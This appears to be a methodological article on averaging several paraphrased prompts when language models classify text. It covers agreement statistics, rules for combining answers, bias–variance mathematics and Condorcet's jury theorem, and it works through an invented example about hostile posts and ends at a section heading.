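# Averaging several phrasings of a classification prompt: effects on the reliability and bias of language-model labels

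## Classifying text with a prompt, and why one phrasing may not be enough

Prompt-based text classification uses a general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Llama, to sort texts into categories described in ordinary words. The user writes an instruction, attaches a text and lists the permitted labels, and the model picks one. Much of the appeal is that the user does not have to train a special classifier on thousands of hand-labelled examples. However, the label can depend on how the instruction is worded. A common remedy is to ask the model the same question in several wordings and average the answers or take a vote.

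Social scientists use such labels as data. For example, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had models sort the titles of bills in the US Congress into 21 policy topics and classify survey answers as emotional or neutral. Software developers use language models as judges to grade the output of other models. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists this among the workflows that rely on the same input always producing the same answer. Language models are also used for content moderation, which Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, counts among the simpler coding tasks for which researchers have reported accurate labels at low cost.

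### From a prompt to a label

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, compare such a model to a logistic regression with a vast number of possible outcomes. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the text ends with a request to choose between two labels, most of the probability should fall on the tokens that begin those labels, and the model then works as a classifier.

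The simplest output is the label itself. Some services also report the probability of each label, which shows how close the alternatives were. The prompt can also ask for a score, such as hostility from 0 to 100, which the model generates like any other text. If the reply is free-form, a program has to turn "This phrase is positive" into "positive". *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) calls the component that does this an extractor. Many users avoid this step by forcing the reply into a fixed format.

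A researcher wants to know whether this post is hostile towards immigrants: "Another two hundred arrived this week. My daughter has waited a year for a school place. When does anyone ask us?" The researcher tries three phrasings of the question. The post and the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Phrasing, followed by the post | Probability of "hostile" | More probable label |
|---|---|---|
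| Is the following post hostile or not hostile towards immigrants? | 0.56 | hostile |
| Read this post and decide whether it is hostile or not hostile towards immigrants. | 0.47 | not hostile |
| Label the post below as hostile or not hostile towards immigrants. | 0.61 | hostile |

The three phrasings are paraphrases because they ask the same thing, offer the same labels and add no information. A prompt that defined hostility, gave the model a persona or asked it to reason before answering would be a changed instruction. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a language model which of two business models was more likely to succeed. The answers moved by 85 percentage points when the prompt referred to an environmental activist's viewpoint instead of the founder's, but that prompt had changed the question. When answers differ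 between paraphrases, a changed question can't be the reason.

### Sampling, phrasing and model

By default a model does not always output its most probable token. The software draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the first phrasing, sent a hundred times, would return "hostile" about 56 times. A setting called temperature controls how lopsided the draw is. If z(t) is the score of token t and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing t is

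p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between the scores. If the two labels share all the probability between them, the first phrasing's 56 per cent at T = 1 becomes about 62 per cent at T = 0.5 and about 92 per cent at T = 0.1. The formula breaks down at zero, so software treats "temperature 0" as an order to take the top token every time, and the lottery is over.

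That removes most of the variation between identical requests. The rest arises because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem on hosted services to server load. The load determines how many requests the server processes together, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the scores. This can change the label only when the top two labels have nearly equal scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8, the range for borderline texts like the immigration post.

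Variation between runs at temperature zero matters more in some cases than in others. In *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of medical AI systems, it disappeared for three of four locally run models and was slight for the fourth. Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o, by now an old model, the same request a hundred times and saw the probability of one answer range from 0.68 to 0.92, a spread that they say persists at temperature zero. Every value in that range is above one half, so the top answer would have been the same each time. Models that write out a chain of reasoning first are more susceptible, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a tiny early difference can change the rest of the chain. Some services also do not let the user set the temperature.

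Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the effect of wording. The model computes different scores for different phrasings, and temperature only affects how it chooses a label from those scores. If anything, temperature zero makes the disagreement starker. The first two phrasings in the table are nine percentage points apart, but at temperature zero one returns "hostile" every time and the other returns "not hostile" every time. A researcher who runs only the first phrasing, even twice, gets the same label each time and has no sign that an equally good wording gives the opposite result. Liu found this kind of disagreement when comparing twenty equivalent wordings at temperature zero.

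Labels also depend on the model, because models learn from different data and their developers make different decisions about them. Two models can give different labels for the same phrasing at any temperature. When Camuffo and colleagues asked six language models to compare the same pair of business models, one chose the first option every time and another chose the second in 85 per cent of runs. They therefore measure reliability separately by repeating a prompt, changing its wording and changing the model. A good result on one check is no evidence about the other two.

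### Reliability and bias

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same text agree, whether or not they are right. Bias is error in a consistent direction, which remains after averaging many measurements. Suppose human coders give the immigration post a hostility score of 60 out of 100, and two models each score it under five phrasings of the prompt.

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 | Phrasing 5 | Average | Human score |
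|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 75 | 55 | 85 | 45 | 60 | 60 |

Model A is reliable but wrong, because all five phrasings produce the same error and averaging them does not remove it. Model B is off by as much as 25 points on a single phrasing, but its average matches the human score. Someone who checked only for consistency would therefore choose Model A.

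The table shows a shared error for Model A, meaning a mistake that all the phrasings produce on the same text. One post cannot establish a bias, but the error amounts to bias if the model also scores other posts too low. Fang and colleagues give a real case in which a model rated how specific students' study goals were, on a scale from 0 to 2. It differed from the experts on seven of ten conversations, and every time it was one point too high. The model's written explanations suggested that it was also giving credit for goals that were measurable and actionable, because the prompt had not defined "specific" tightly enough. Revising the instructions brought the scores close to the experts'. Paraphrases of the original prompt would have had the same gap in the definition and quite possibly produced the same error.

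Which errors matter most depends on what the labels are for. Suppose human coders find 200 hostile posts in a collection of 1,000, a prevalence of 20 per cent. One model misses 40 of them and wrongly flags 40 harmless posts, so it makes 80 errors but still gives the correct prevalence. Another misses 10 and wrongly flags 50. It makes only 60 errors, but its estimate of prevalence is too high, at 24 per cent. A moderator who acts on individual posts would probably prefer the second model, while a political scientist estimating how common hostility is should prefer the first.

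High accuracy is not enough when comparing groups. If a model misses hostility more often in posts from the left than in posts from the right, or the reverse, it will create a false difference between them, which is one form of political slant. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and others, warn that even a model with 95 per cent accuracy can mislead a statistical analysis if its few errors are correlated with the variables under study.

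The usual standard for all these judgements is a set of human reference labels, which people produce by reading a sample of the texts and labelling them according to a written codebook. These labels are imperfect because coders make mistakes and, on some subjects, disagree for good reasons. Fang and colleagues name hate speech as a task on which human annotators will inevitably disagree. Where people agree only moderately with one another, it is unrealistic to expect a model to agree almost perfectly with their labels.

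### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. A rater here may be a person, a model or a phrasing of the prompt. Suppose a model labels the same 100 posts using two of the phrasings.

| | Second phrasing: hostile | Second phrasing: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phrasing: hostile | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First phrasing: not hostile | 10 | 70 | 80 |
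| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 posts, or 85 per cent. But two raters who rarely use the label "hostile" will agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much agreement would arise if each rater gave out labels at random while keeping to its own overall rates. Here both would land on "hostile" with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 and both on "not hostile" with probability 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so chance agreement is 0.65. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

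kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Prevalence strongly affects kappa. Suppose raw agreement is still 85 per cent but hostile posts are rare. Of 100 posts, both phrasings flag 1, the first alone flags 7, the second alone flags 8, and neither flags the other 84. Chance agreement rises to about 0.844, and kappa drops to 0.04. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe the same effect in medical tests and recommend looking at agreement on each category separately. In this example, the two phrasings apply the label "hostile" 17 times in total, but only 2 of those labels (12 per cent) are on a post that both flag, compared with 67 per cent in the first table. Hateful posts are often a small minority of a collection, so the raw agreement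 percentage can be close to meaningless for them.

The usual measure of agreement among more than two raters is Fleiss' kappa. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each text, averages these shares over all texts and corrects for chance (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters*). For the immigration post, two phrasings gave the label "hostile" and one did not, so one of the three pairs agrees. The chance correction uses the label rates of all raters pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rates. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works with any number of raters, handles missing labels and has a version for ordered scales, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In the study-goals example, Fang and colleagues started with an alpha of 0.222 between model and experts and reached 0.894 with the final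 prompt.

Researchers use these statistics for two different comparisons, which are easy to confuse in a results table. Agreement among phrasings measures reliability, while agreement between a model's labels and human reference labels measures something closer to correctness. A model that behaved like Model A on every post would score very well on the first comparison and badly on the second. Combining phrasings was meant to address disagreement among them, but people who use the labels want them to be correct, so it matters which errors the method removes.

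## How several phrasings are written, checked and combined

A prompt ensemble consists of several phrasings of one question and a rule for combining the answers. To build one, a researcher defines the question, writes it in several ways, checks that the versions mean the same thing and chooses a rule. Each step needs care. Answers to bad paraphrases can outvote answers to good ones, and two reasonable rules can give opposite labels for the same answers.

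### Writing the phrasings

The task, labels, label definitions, answer format and scoring mode should be the same in every phrasing, because changing any of them can shift the answers independently of the wording. Camuffo and colleagues presented one claim about two business models to GPT-4o-mini as a yes/no question, on a five-point scale and as a request for a probability. The model answered "no" almost every time in the first format and leaned towards "yes" in the other two. Definitions also affect the answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), labels from prompts with explicit classification rules matched those of human coders about three percentage points more often than labels from prompts without them.

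Within those limits, a researcher can easily write three or five versions by hand, but it is now common to have a language model write them. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade dialogue, answers and summaries. They kept each original prompt and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases, which people then reviewed. The paraphrasing model must be told what not to change. The instructions in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) forbid any change to the class names, the answer letters and their order, or the required answer format.

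Back-translation, an older method, uses a program to translate the prompt into another language and back. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) produced seven German versions of each prompt and seven English versions of each of those. They ranked the 49 candidates by how probable the two translation steps were and kept the best. This kind of paraphrasing can turn "x shares a border with y" into "x has a common border with y".

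Automatic methods can also produce garbled prompts and wrong answers. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) rephrased prompts by back-translating them through five languages, swapping in synonyms and deleting common words. "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" became "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" and, after translation through Japanese, a question about "the goodly places". The original prompt had produced the right answer, Heidelberg. Of the full set of 30 prompts, four produced Heidelberg and seven produced Erlangen, so the ensemble's answer was wrong.

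### Checking that they ask the same question

One automatic check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program turns each prompt into an embedding and measures how close two embeddings are. Subasic and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.80 as high, and their prompts averaged 0.93, where 1 means identical. The prompts shared relatively few words, so they were not near-copies. Three people also rated whether each pair of prompts called for the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

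These checks would catch an error like "goodly places", but they can miss smaller changes. One prompt in that study asks whether a reply is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy reply could be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a model could correctly give different answers. High similarity also did not predict stable answers (the correlation was −0.11, not significantly different from zero). In the immigration example, "hostile towards immigrants" and "hostile towards immigration" differ by a few letters but are different questions. A careful reader can apply a stricter test than any similarity score by looking for a text that should get different labels under the two wordings.

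The last check is a trial run, because a phrasing might draw replies that contain no label, such as "This post expresses frustration with public services". When this happens only occasionally, Camuffo and colleagues reject the reply and ask again. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) counts an answer without a valid label as no prediction.

If a phrasing regularly breaks the answer format, the researcher has to drop it. The failures are probably concentrated on borderline posts, where a model is more likely to hedge. The phrasing's vote would then be missing mostly on the hard posts, leaving four votes, which can tie. Using a program to guess the missing label may do more harm than leaving it blank. For example, a program that searches for the word "hostile" would count the reply "I would not call this hostile" as a hostile label.

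### Counterbalancing

Some features of a prompt, such as the order of the options, push the answer in a known direction, and the researcher can vary them so that their effects cancel. When Camuffo and colleagues swapped the order of two business models, all three language models they tested showed some change. Suppose there are two labels, and listing one first adds 0.08 to its probability. A post that should get 0.50 for "hostile" then gets 0.58 when "hostile" comes first and 0.42 when it comes second, and the average is 0.50. Camuffo and colleagues recommend random order, which evens out the effect over many texts. Running every phrasing in both orders evens it out for each text but takes twice as many runs.

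Leading questions can be paired in the same way. "Would you agree that this post is hostile?" encourages a yes, so the researcher also asks "Would you agree that this post is not hostile?" and reverses the second answer before combining the two. A model that answers yes to both produces one vote for each label, which reveals the bias and cancels it. The cancellation is exact only if both questions push equally strongly toward yes and the model handles "not" correctly. A neutral question is usually better where one exists.

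Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *PREFER*, use a related method to reduce overconfidence. They have the model rate its confidence that each answer is correct and, separately, that each answer should be ruled out, then subtract the second rating from the first. For example, if "hostile" gets 0.8 and 0.6 and "not hostile" gets 0.7 and 0.2, their net scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so "not hostile" is chosen despite its lower first rating.

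### Combining the answers

The first three phrasings of the immigration question gave probabilities of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.61 for "hostile". The table adds two more phrasings and a second run in which all five ask for a hostility score from 0 to 100. The numbers are again invented.

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 | Phrasing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "hostile" | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
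| Label at temperature zero | hostile | not hostile | hostile | hostile | not hostile |
| Hostility score | 58 | 45 | 64 | 52 | 21 |

In the formulas below, n is the number of phrasings. For phrasing i, p(i) is the probability of "hostile", s(i) is the score, w(i) is the weight, and v(i) is 1 if the label is "hostile" and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "hostile" if Σ v(i) > n/2 | 3 of 5 votes | hostile |
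| Mean score | Σ s(i) / n | 48 | none; the score is the result |
| Mean probability | "hostile" if Σ p(i) / n ≥ 0.5 | 0.47 | not hostile |
| Lower threshold | "hostile" if Σ p(i) / n ≥ 0.4 | 0.47 | hostile |
| Consensus of four | a label needs at least 4 votes | 3 against 2 | no label |
| Learned weights | "hostile" if Σ w(i)v(i) > Σ w(i)(1 − v(i)) | 3.14 against 3.98 | not hostile |
| Dawid–Skene | "hostile" if its estimated probability ≥ 0.5 | 0.25 | not hostile |

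The majority vote and the mean probability disagree because of the fifth phrasing. Its 0.18 outweighs three narrow results on the other side when the probabilities are averaged, but counts no more than the second phrasing's 0.47 in a vote. Voting ignores how close each answer was, which affects bias as well as noise. An odd number of phrasings prevents ties between two labels. With more than two labels, ties are still possible, and *MAF* (2026), a method for classifying sentiment, breaks them at random.

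Jiang and colleagues instead averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This penalizes any label that even one phrasing makes very improbable. For the five answers, this method gives 0.46 instead of the ordinary mean of 0.47. If the fifth probability were 0.01, it would give 0.31 instead of 0.44.

Some services do not report probabilities, but a researcher can estimate them by sampling each phrasing repeatedly at temperature 1. With 20 draws per phrasing, about 47 of the 100 answers should be "hostile", so a majority vote over all the draws would label the post "not hostile". Camuffo and colleagues combine answers in stages, first within each phrasing, then across phrasings, then across models. A majority vote within each phrasing would most likely produce three "hostile" labels and two "not hostile" labels, and the post would again be labelled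 "hostile".

For scores, the median (here 52) is less sensitive than the mean to one stray answer. Camuffo and colleagues also suggest converting the scores to z-scores before averaging. The researcher takes each score, subtracts that phrasing's mean over all texts and divides by that phrasing's standard deviation, so that a phrasing with generally high scores does not dominate. The resulting z-scores are useful for ranking posts, but they no longer show how hostile the collection is overall, because every phrasing now averages zero.

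A threshold of one half makes sense if the probabilities are accurate and the two kinds of error are equally serious. A moderator who would rather check a harmless post than miss a hostile one can lower the threshold to 0.4, or flag a post that gets at least two of five votes. The threshold is best chosen on a sample with human reference labels, because choosing it after seeing the results would let the researcher pick the conclusion.

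A consensus rule leaves a text unlabelled when the answers from different phrasings vary too much. Subasic and colleagues test a version that requires more than half the answers to be identical. They call this "plurality" and use "majority" for the most common answer, however few phrasings produce it, which is roughly the reverse of ordinary usage. On tasks with more than two possible answers, five phrasings produced no such consensus in 41 per cent of cases. They also test a version that uses the average in those cases. Discarding texts without a consensus is reasonable if people will label them instead. Otherwise, the remaining texts are the easier ones, and a prevalence calculated from them may not hold for the whole collection.

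The last two rules allow for phrasings of different quality. Suppose that, on a human-labelled sample, phrasings 1, 3 and 4 are wrong on 26 per cent of posts and phrasings 2 and 5 on 12 per cent. A common choice of weight, for an error rate e and two labels, is

w = ln((1 − e) / e).

The less accurate phrasings get a weight of 1.05 each and the others 1.99, so two good votes beat three poor ones.

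Dawid–Skene, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979, estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error, and it can do so without human labels. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and calculates how often each phrasing agrees with them. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every text, then recalculates the rates, and repeats until the numbers settle. Let q be the prevalence of hostile posts, a(i) the share of hostile posts that phrasing i labels correctly, and b(i) the share of harmless posts that it labels correctly. The two labels are then weighed by

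H = q × Π a(i)^v(i) × (1 − a(i))^(1 − v(i))

N = (1 − q) × Π (1 − b(i))^v(i) × b(i)^(1 − v(i)),

where Π means multiplying over all phrasings, and the probability of "hostile" is H / (H + N). Say the method settles on a prevalence of 0.2. Phrasings 1, 3 and 4 catch 90 per cent of hostile posts but clear only 70 per cent of harmless ones, while phrasings 2 and 5 catch 80 per cent and clear 90 per cent. Then H = 0.2 × 0.9³ × 0.2² = 0.0058 and N = 0.8 × 0.3³ × 0.9² = 0.0175, which makes the probability 0.25. Three "hostile" votes from phrasings that flag too much are weak evidence. The multiplication assumes that, given the true label, the phrasings err independently, and phrasings that share a model often do not.

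The same post has been labelled hostile, labelled not hostile, and left unlabelled. Camuffo and colleagues therefore want researchers to commit to a rule before collecting the labels.

### How the methods developed

Early work tested the recall of facts rather than classification. Jiang and colleagues tried to retrieve facts from BERT, an early language model, and found that a fact missing under one wording could appear under another. They took new wordings from Wikipedia sentences and back-translation, averaged over the best ones, and learned weights for them from known facts. The wordings were not always equivalent. For a person's religion, for example, "x who converted to y" replaced "x is affiliated with the y religion". The learned weights tended to concentrate on one prompt, with the others as supplements.

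Weights of this kind require labelled data. In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) instead estimated each prompt's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between prompts, much as Dawid–Skene does. They also estimated which prompts tended to make the same errors. This mattered because when at least one of two prompts got a text wrong, both did about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for independent prompts with 60 per cent accuracy. A simple vote ignores both these shared errors and the differences in accuracy.

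In *PromptBoosting*, Hou, O'Connor and colleagues (2022) relied on labels instead. Boosting trains a series of weak classifiers, each giving extra weight to the texts that the previous ones got wrong, and combines them in a weighted vote. They made many classifiers from only ten prompts by changing which output words stood for which label. With PREFER (2024), Zhang and colleagues showed the model examples that its current prompt had got wrong, asked it for reasons and had it write a better prompt, so the method does not need a fixed pool of prompts. The new prompts are meant to add what the old ones lacked, so they are changed instructions rather than paraphrases.

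Kamoda and colleagues adapted their method from image recognition, where a program classifies several altered copies of a picture and combines the results. Small edits are more likely to change the meaning of a sentence than flipping a photograph is to change what it shows. The method added up the probabilities of identical answers across the paraphrased prompts and needed no training for each type of question. Its main weakness was poor paraphrases. When GPT-3 wrote the paraphrases instead, the ensemble improved accuracy for three of the four models retested.

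In 2024 Tonolini and colleagues also learned the weights, using a Bayesian method. According to *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the method fits the weights to a small labelled sample and includes a term that discourages relying on a single prompt. It also uses variation between equivalent prompts to measure the model's uncertainty. In *Strength in Numbers* (2023), Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze had already used agreement between prompts to estimate confidence.

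Recent work has mostly kept the simpler methods. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) uses four prompts for each argument and several voting rules, and Subasic and colleagues combine the results of five phrasings by voting and averaging. Camuffo and colleagues start with a majority vote and switch to Dawid–Skene when kappa between models falls below 0.6. There is less reason to collect wordings from Wikipedia or search for the best output words now that models follow plain instructions.

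### Paraphrases, repeats, panels and specialised prompts

In reports, "ensemble" often refers to any of several methods that collect many answers about one text. In a paraphrase ensemble, one model answers the same question worded in different ways, so the answers vary with the wording.

*BT-APE* (2026), a method for classifying software requirements, runs each prompt three times at temperature zero and takes the majority label. Because the wording stays the same, this helps only with variation between runs, not variation between phrasings.

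Giving the same phrasing to a panel of different models can reduce errors peculiar to one model, but not errors caused by a fault in the question. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) compares a panel of three models with one model that answers three interpretations of a question. Neither method is a paraphrase ensemble, because the panel uses only one phrasing and the interpretation prompt also tells the model to add relevant facts before answering.

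Specialised prompts each check something different. For the immigration post, one could ask whether the writer refers to immigrants as a group, another whether the writer blames them for a harm, and a third whether the writer wants them removed. If the answers are yes, yes and no, all three can be correct. The codebook has to define which combination counts as hostile. A majority vote would instead label the post hostile if any two answers were yes. Arora and colleagues' prompts are an intermediate case. "Who went to the park?" and "Did John go to the park?" draw attention to different parts of a text, but the answers serve as votes on the same label.

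### The cost in calls

The total number of model calls is the number of texts multiplied by the number of phrasings, repeats per phrasing and models. Labelling 1,000 posts with five phrasings, run once each on one model at temperature zero, takes 5,000 calls, or 10,000 if each phrasing is run in both option orders. For a single label, Camuffo and colleagues set a minimum of three phrasings with ten repeats each, or 30 calls per text. They recommend three to five phrasings, 20 repeats of each and two models, or 120 to 200 calls per text.

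Language-model services usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so repeated chains of reasoning are expensive. In *PEDAL*, Prabhu (2024) varied the worked examples in the prompt instead of sampling several chains of reasoning from one prompt. On a set of arithmetic problems, this cut the tokens one model wrote per question from 503 to 192 but raised the tokens it read from 903 to 1,342. When the output is a one-word label, most of the cost comes from reading the text again for every phrasing.

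With two labels and five phrasings, a researcher can stop as soon as three votes agree without changing the result. Subasic and colleagues also train a small classifier to predict whether the first answer will match the consensus, and calculate that this reduces the average from five calls per text to about two. That estimate looks too favourable for tasks with more than two possible answers. They assume that the classifier skips the extra calls for 69 per cent of all texts, but that figure applies only to texts whose first answer does match the consensus, which by their own count are 44 per cent of the total on such tasks. Correcting for this, and for the unstable texts that the classifier wrongly skips, raises the average to about three calls.

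## The mathematics of averaging: what it removes and what it leaves

The contrast between Model A, whose five scores for one post were all about 30 points too low, and Model B, whose errors cancelled, has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model scores posts for hostility from 0 to 100. Its score for one post under phrasing i is

x(i) = t + c + d(i) + u(i),

where t is the human coders' score, c is the error common to all phrasings on that post, d(i) is the further error due to phrasing i, and u(i) is random noise that changes from run to run. Over all the phrasings and runs the researcher might have used, d(i) and u(i) average zero. Any part of them that did not would belong to c. The average over k phrasings is

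t + c + Σ d(i)/k + Σ u(i)/k.

The last two terms tend to shrink as k grows, but the common error c does not, because the average of k copies of c is c. Model A had a c of −30 and almost no other error, while Model B's error was almost entirely in the last two terms.

### Squared bias and variance

A common measure of how wrong a set of scores is, taken over many posts, is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from the human scores. It splits into two parts. Let b be the average error over all posts, which is the bias, and let v be the amount by which the error on a particular post differs from b. The squared error on that post is

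(b + v)² = b² + 2bv + v².

Over all posts v averages zero, so the middle term disappears and

mean squared error = b² + average of v² = squared bias + variance.

For example, if the errors on two posts are 7 and 13, the bias is 10 and the variance is 9. The mean squared error is (49 + 169)/2 = 109, which is 10² + 9.

Averaging several phrasings acts on the variance. Suppose each phrasing's errors have variance s² and the errors of any two phrasings have correlation r across posts. The sum of k such errors has a variance made up of k terms of s² and k(k − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of phrasings. An average is the sum divided by k, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by k²:

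[ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] / k² = s²[r + (1 − r)/k].

The same formula appears in *Random Forests*, a textbook chapter on classifiers that average hundreds of decision trees. According to the chapter, the average has the same bias as a single tree, so any improvement has to come from lower variance.

The correlation r has a simple interpretation here. Some posts mislead the model however the question is worded. A sarcastic post might score too low under every phrasing, and a post full of angry slang might score too high under every phrasing. In other words, c varies from post to post around its average b. This variation contributes rs² to the variance, and differences between phrasings and runs contribute the other (1 − r)s². For an average of k phrasings,

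mean squared error = b² + rs² + (1 − r)s²/k.

Only the last term depends on k, the number of phrasings. With a bias of 10 points, s = 5 and r = 0.6, the three terms are 100, 15 and 10/k. The mean squared error is 125 with one phrasing, 117 with five and 115.5 with twenty, and it stays above 115 however many are used. The typical error (the square root) falls from 11.2 points with one phrasing to 10.8 with five. Without the bias, using five phrasings instead of one would lower the mean squared error from 25 to 17, a cut of about a third instead of 6 per cent.

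The formula also shows why repeating one phrasing is a poor substitute for using several. Suppose that, of the 10 units of variance that averaging can remove, 8 come from the wording and 2 from noise. Twenty runs of one phrasing leave 8 + 2/20 = 8.1 units. Five phrasings, run once each, leave 10/5 = 2 units with a quarter as many calls.

A model with no overall bias can still make large shared errors on individual texts. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had small open-weight models estimate quantities to the nearest order of magnitude, then averaged repeated answers to the same prompt. One model, Qwen3-8B, overestimated about as much as it underestimated, so its overall bias was close to zero. Yet averaging five of its answers reduced its average error by only 2.2 per cent, because its answers to any one question were nearly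 all wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. Across all ten models, averaging reduced the average error by about 6 per cent. Shared errors made up about 87 per cent of the squared error, or 82 per cent after excluding the roughly one quarter of questions with doubtful reference answers. Because the prompt did not vary, these figures count any error due to its wording as shared, and using several phrasings might have removed some of it.

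### The effective number of votes

Another way to express the effect of correlation is to ask how many independent answers would give an average with the same variance. With independent answers the variance is s² divided by their number, so the effective number of votes is

s² / (s²[r + (1 − r)/k]) = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For r = 0.6, five phrasings are equivalent to 5/3.4 = 1.47 independent votes and twenty to 20/12.4 = 1.61, so the fifteen extra phrasings add about a seventh of a vote. As k grows, the number of equivalent votes approaches 1/r, which is 1.67 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, to a panel of nine language models and found it equivalent to about 2.2 votes. Averaging helps decision trees much more. According to *Random Forests*, their correlation is typically 0.05 or less, which puts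 the limit at 20 votes or more.

The r in this formula is a correlation between errors, so a researcher needs human reference labels to calculate it and cannot infer it from how often the phrasings agree.

Choosing phrasings that differ more can lower r, but the variance of the average may still rise if the new phrasings are worse. With s = 5, lowering r from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce the variance of a five-phrasing average from 17 to 11. But if the more varied phrasings also raised s to 7, the variance would be 49 × 0.44 = 21.6, which is higher than the original 17. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried something similar on 50 competition mathematics problems, taking a vote over eight attempts at each. With the usual prompt, the model solved 39.3 problems on average. With each of three other strategies, such as working backwards from the constraints, it solved between 36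 and 39. Mixing all four gave 38 to 40, which is no clear gain, since repeated runs with the usual prompt ranged from 34 to 42. These prompts changed the instructions rather than paraphrasing them, but the same trade-off applies to any set of phrasings of unequal quality.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Votes need separate treatment, because a label is simply right or wrong. The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. A group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct, and the theorem makes two assumptions:

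- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

The probability that a majority of k voters is right, for odd k, is then

P(k) = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j),

where the sum runs over every j greater than k/2 and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of k. The theorem says that P(k) increases with k and approaches 1. If each phrasing were right 65 per cent of the time and both assumptions held, a vote of three would be right 72 per cent of the time, a vote of five 76 per cent and a vote of 101 about 99.9 per cent.

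By the same formula, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when p is below one half. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2 per cent. When voters differ in competence, the majority can also be less accurate than the best voter. Suppose one phrasing is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, independently. Their majority is right if the good phrasing is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the good phrasing is wrong and both of the others are right. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.79, so the researcher would do better to use the good phrasing alone.

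If all phrasings always give the same label, independence fails completely, and a vote of any size is exactly as accurate as one phrasing. Real phrasings fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Putting each phrasing to the model in a fresh conversation, where it has no access to the other answers, doesn't guarantee independence. *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never influence one another still tend to be right or wrong together if they rely on the same evidence or the same concepts. All the phrasings in an ensemble present the same post to the same model with the same label definitions.

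In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) analyze a jury whose members all see the same evidence. Each juror interprets it separately and is more likely than not to reach the conclusion that an ideal observer would. However, the evidence itself may mislead, as when the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. As the jury grows, its probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because adding jurors corrects careless readings of the evidence but cannot correct the evidence itself.

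The comparison with text classification needs one adjustment because human coders usually read the same post as the model. A post that would mislead any reader will often mislead both, and their labels will then match. The shared influences that matter most are those that affect the labels from all the phrasings but not the coders' labels. For example, the model may misinterpret a piece of slang, or the prompt may lack a rule that the coders learned in training.

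### When more votes lower accuracy

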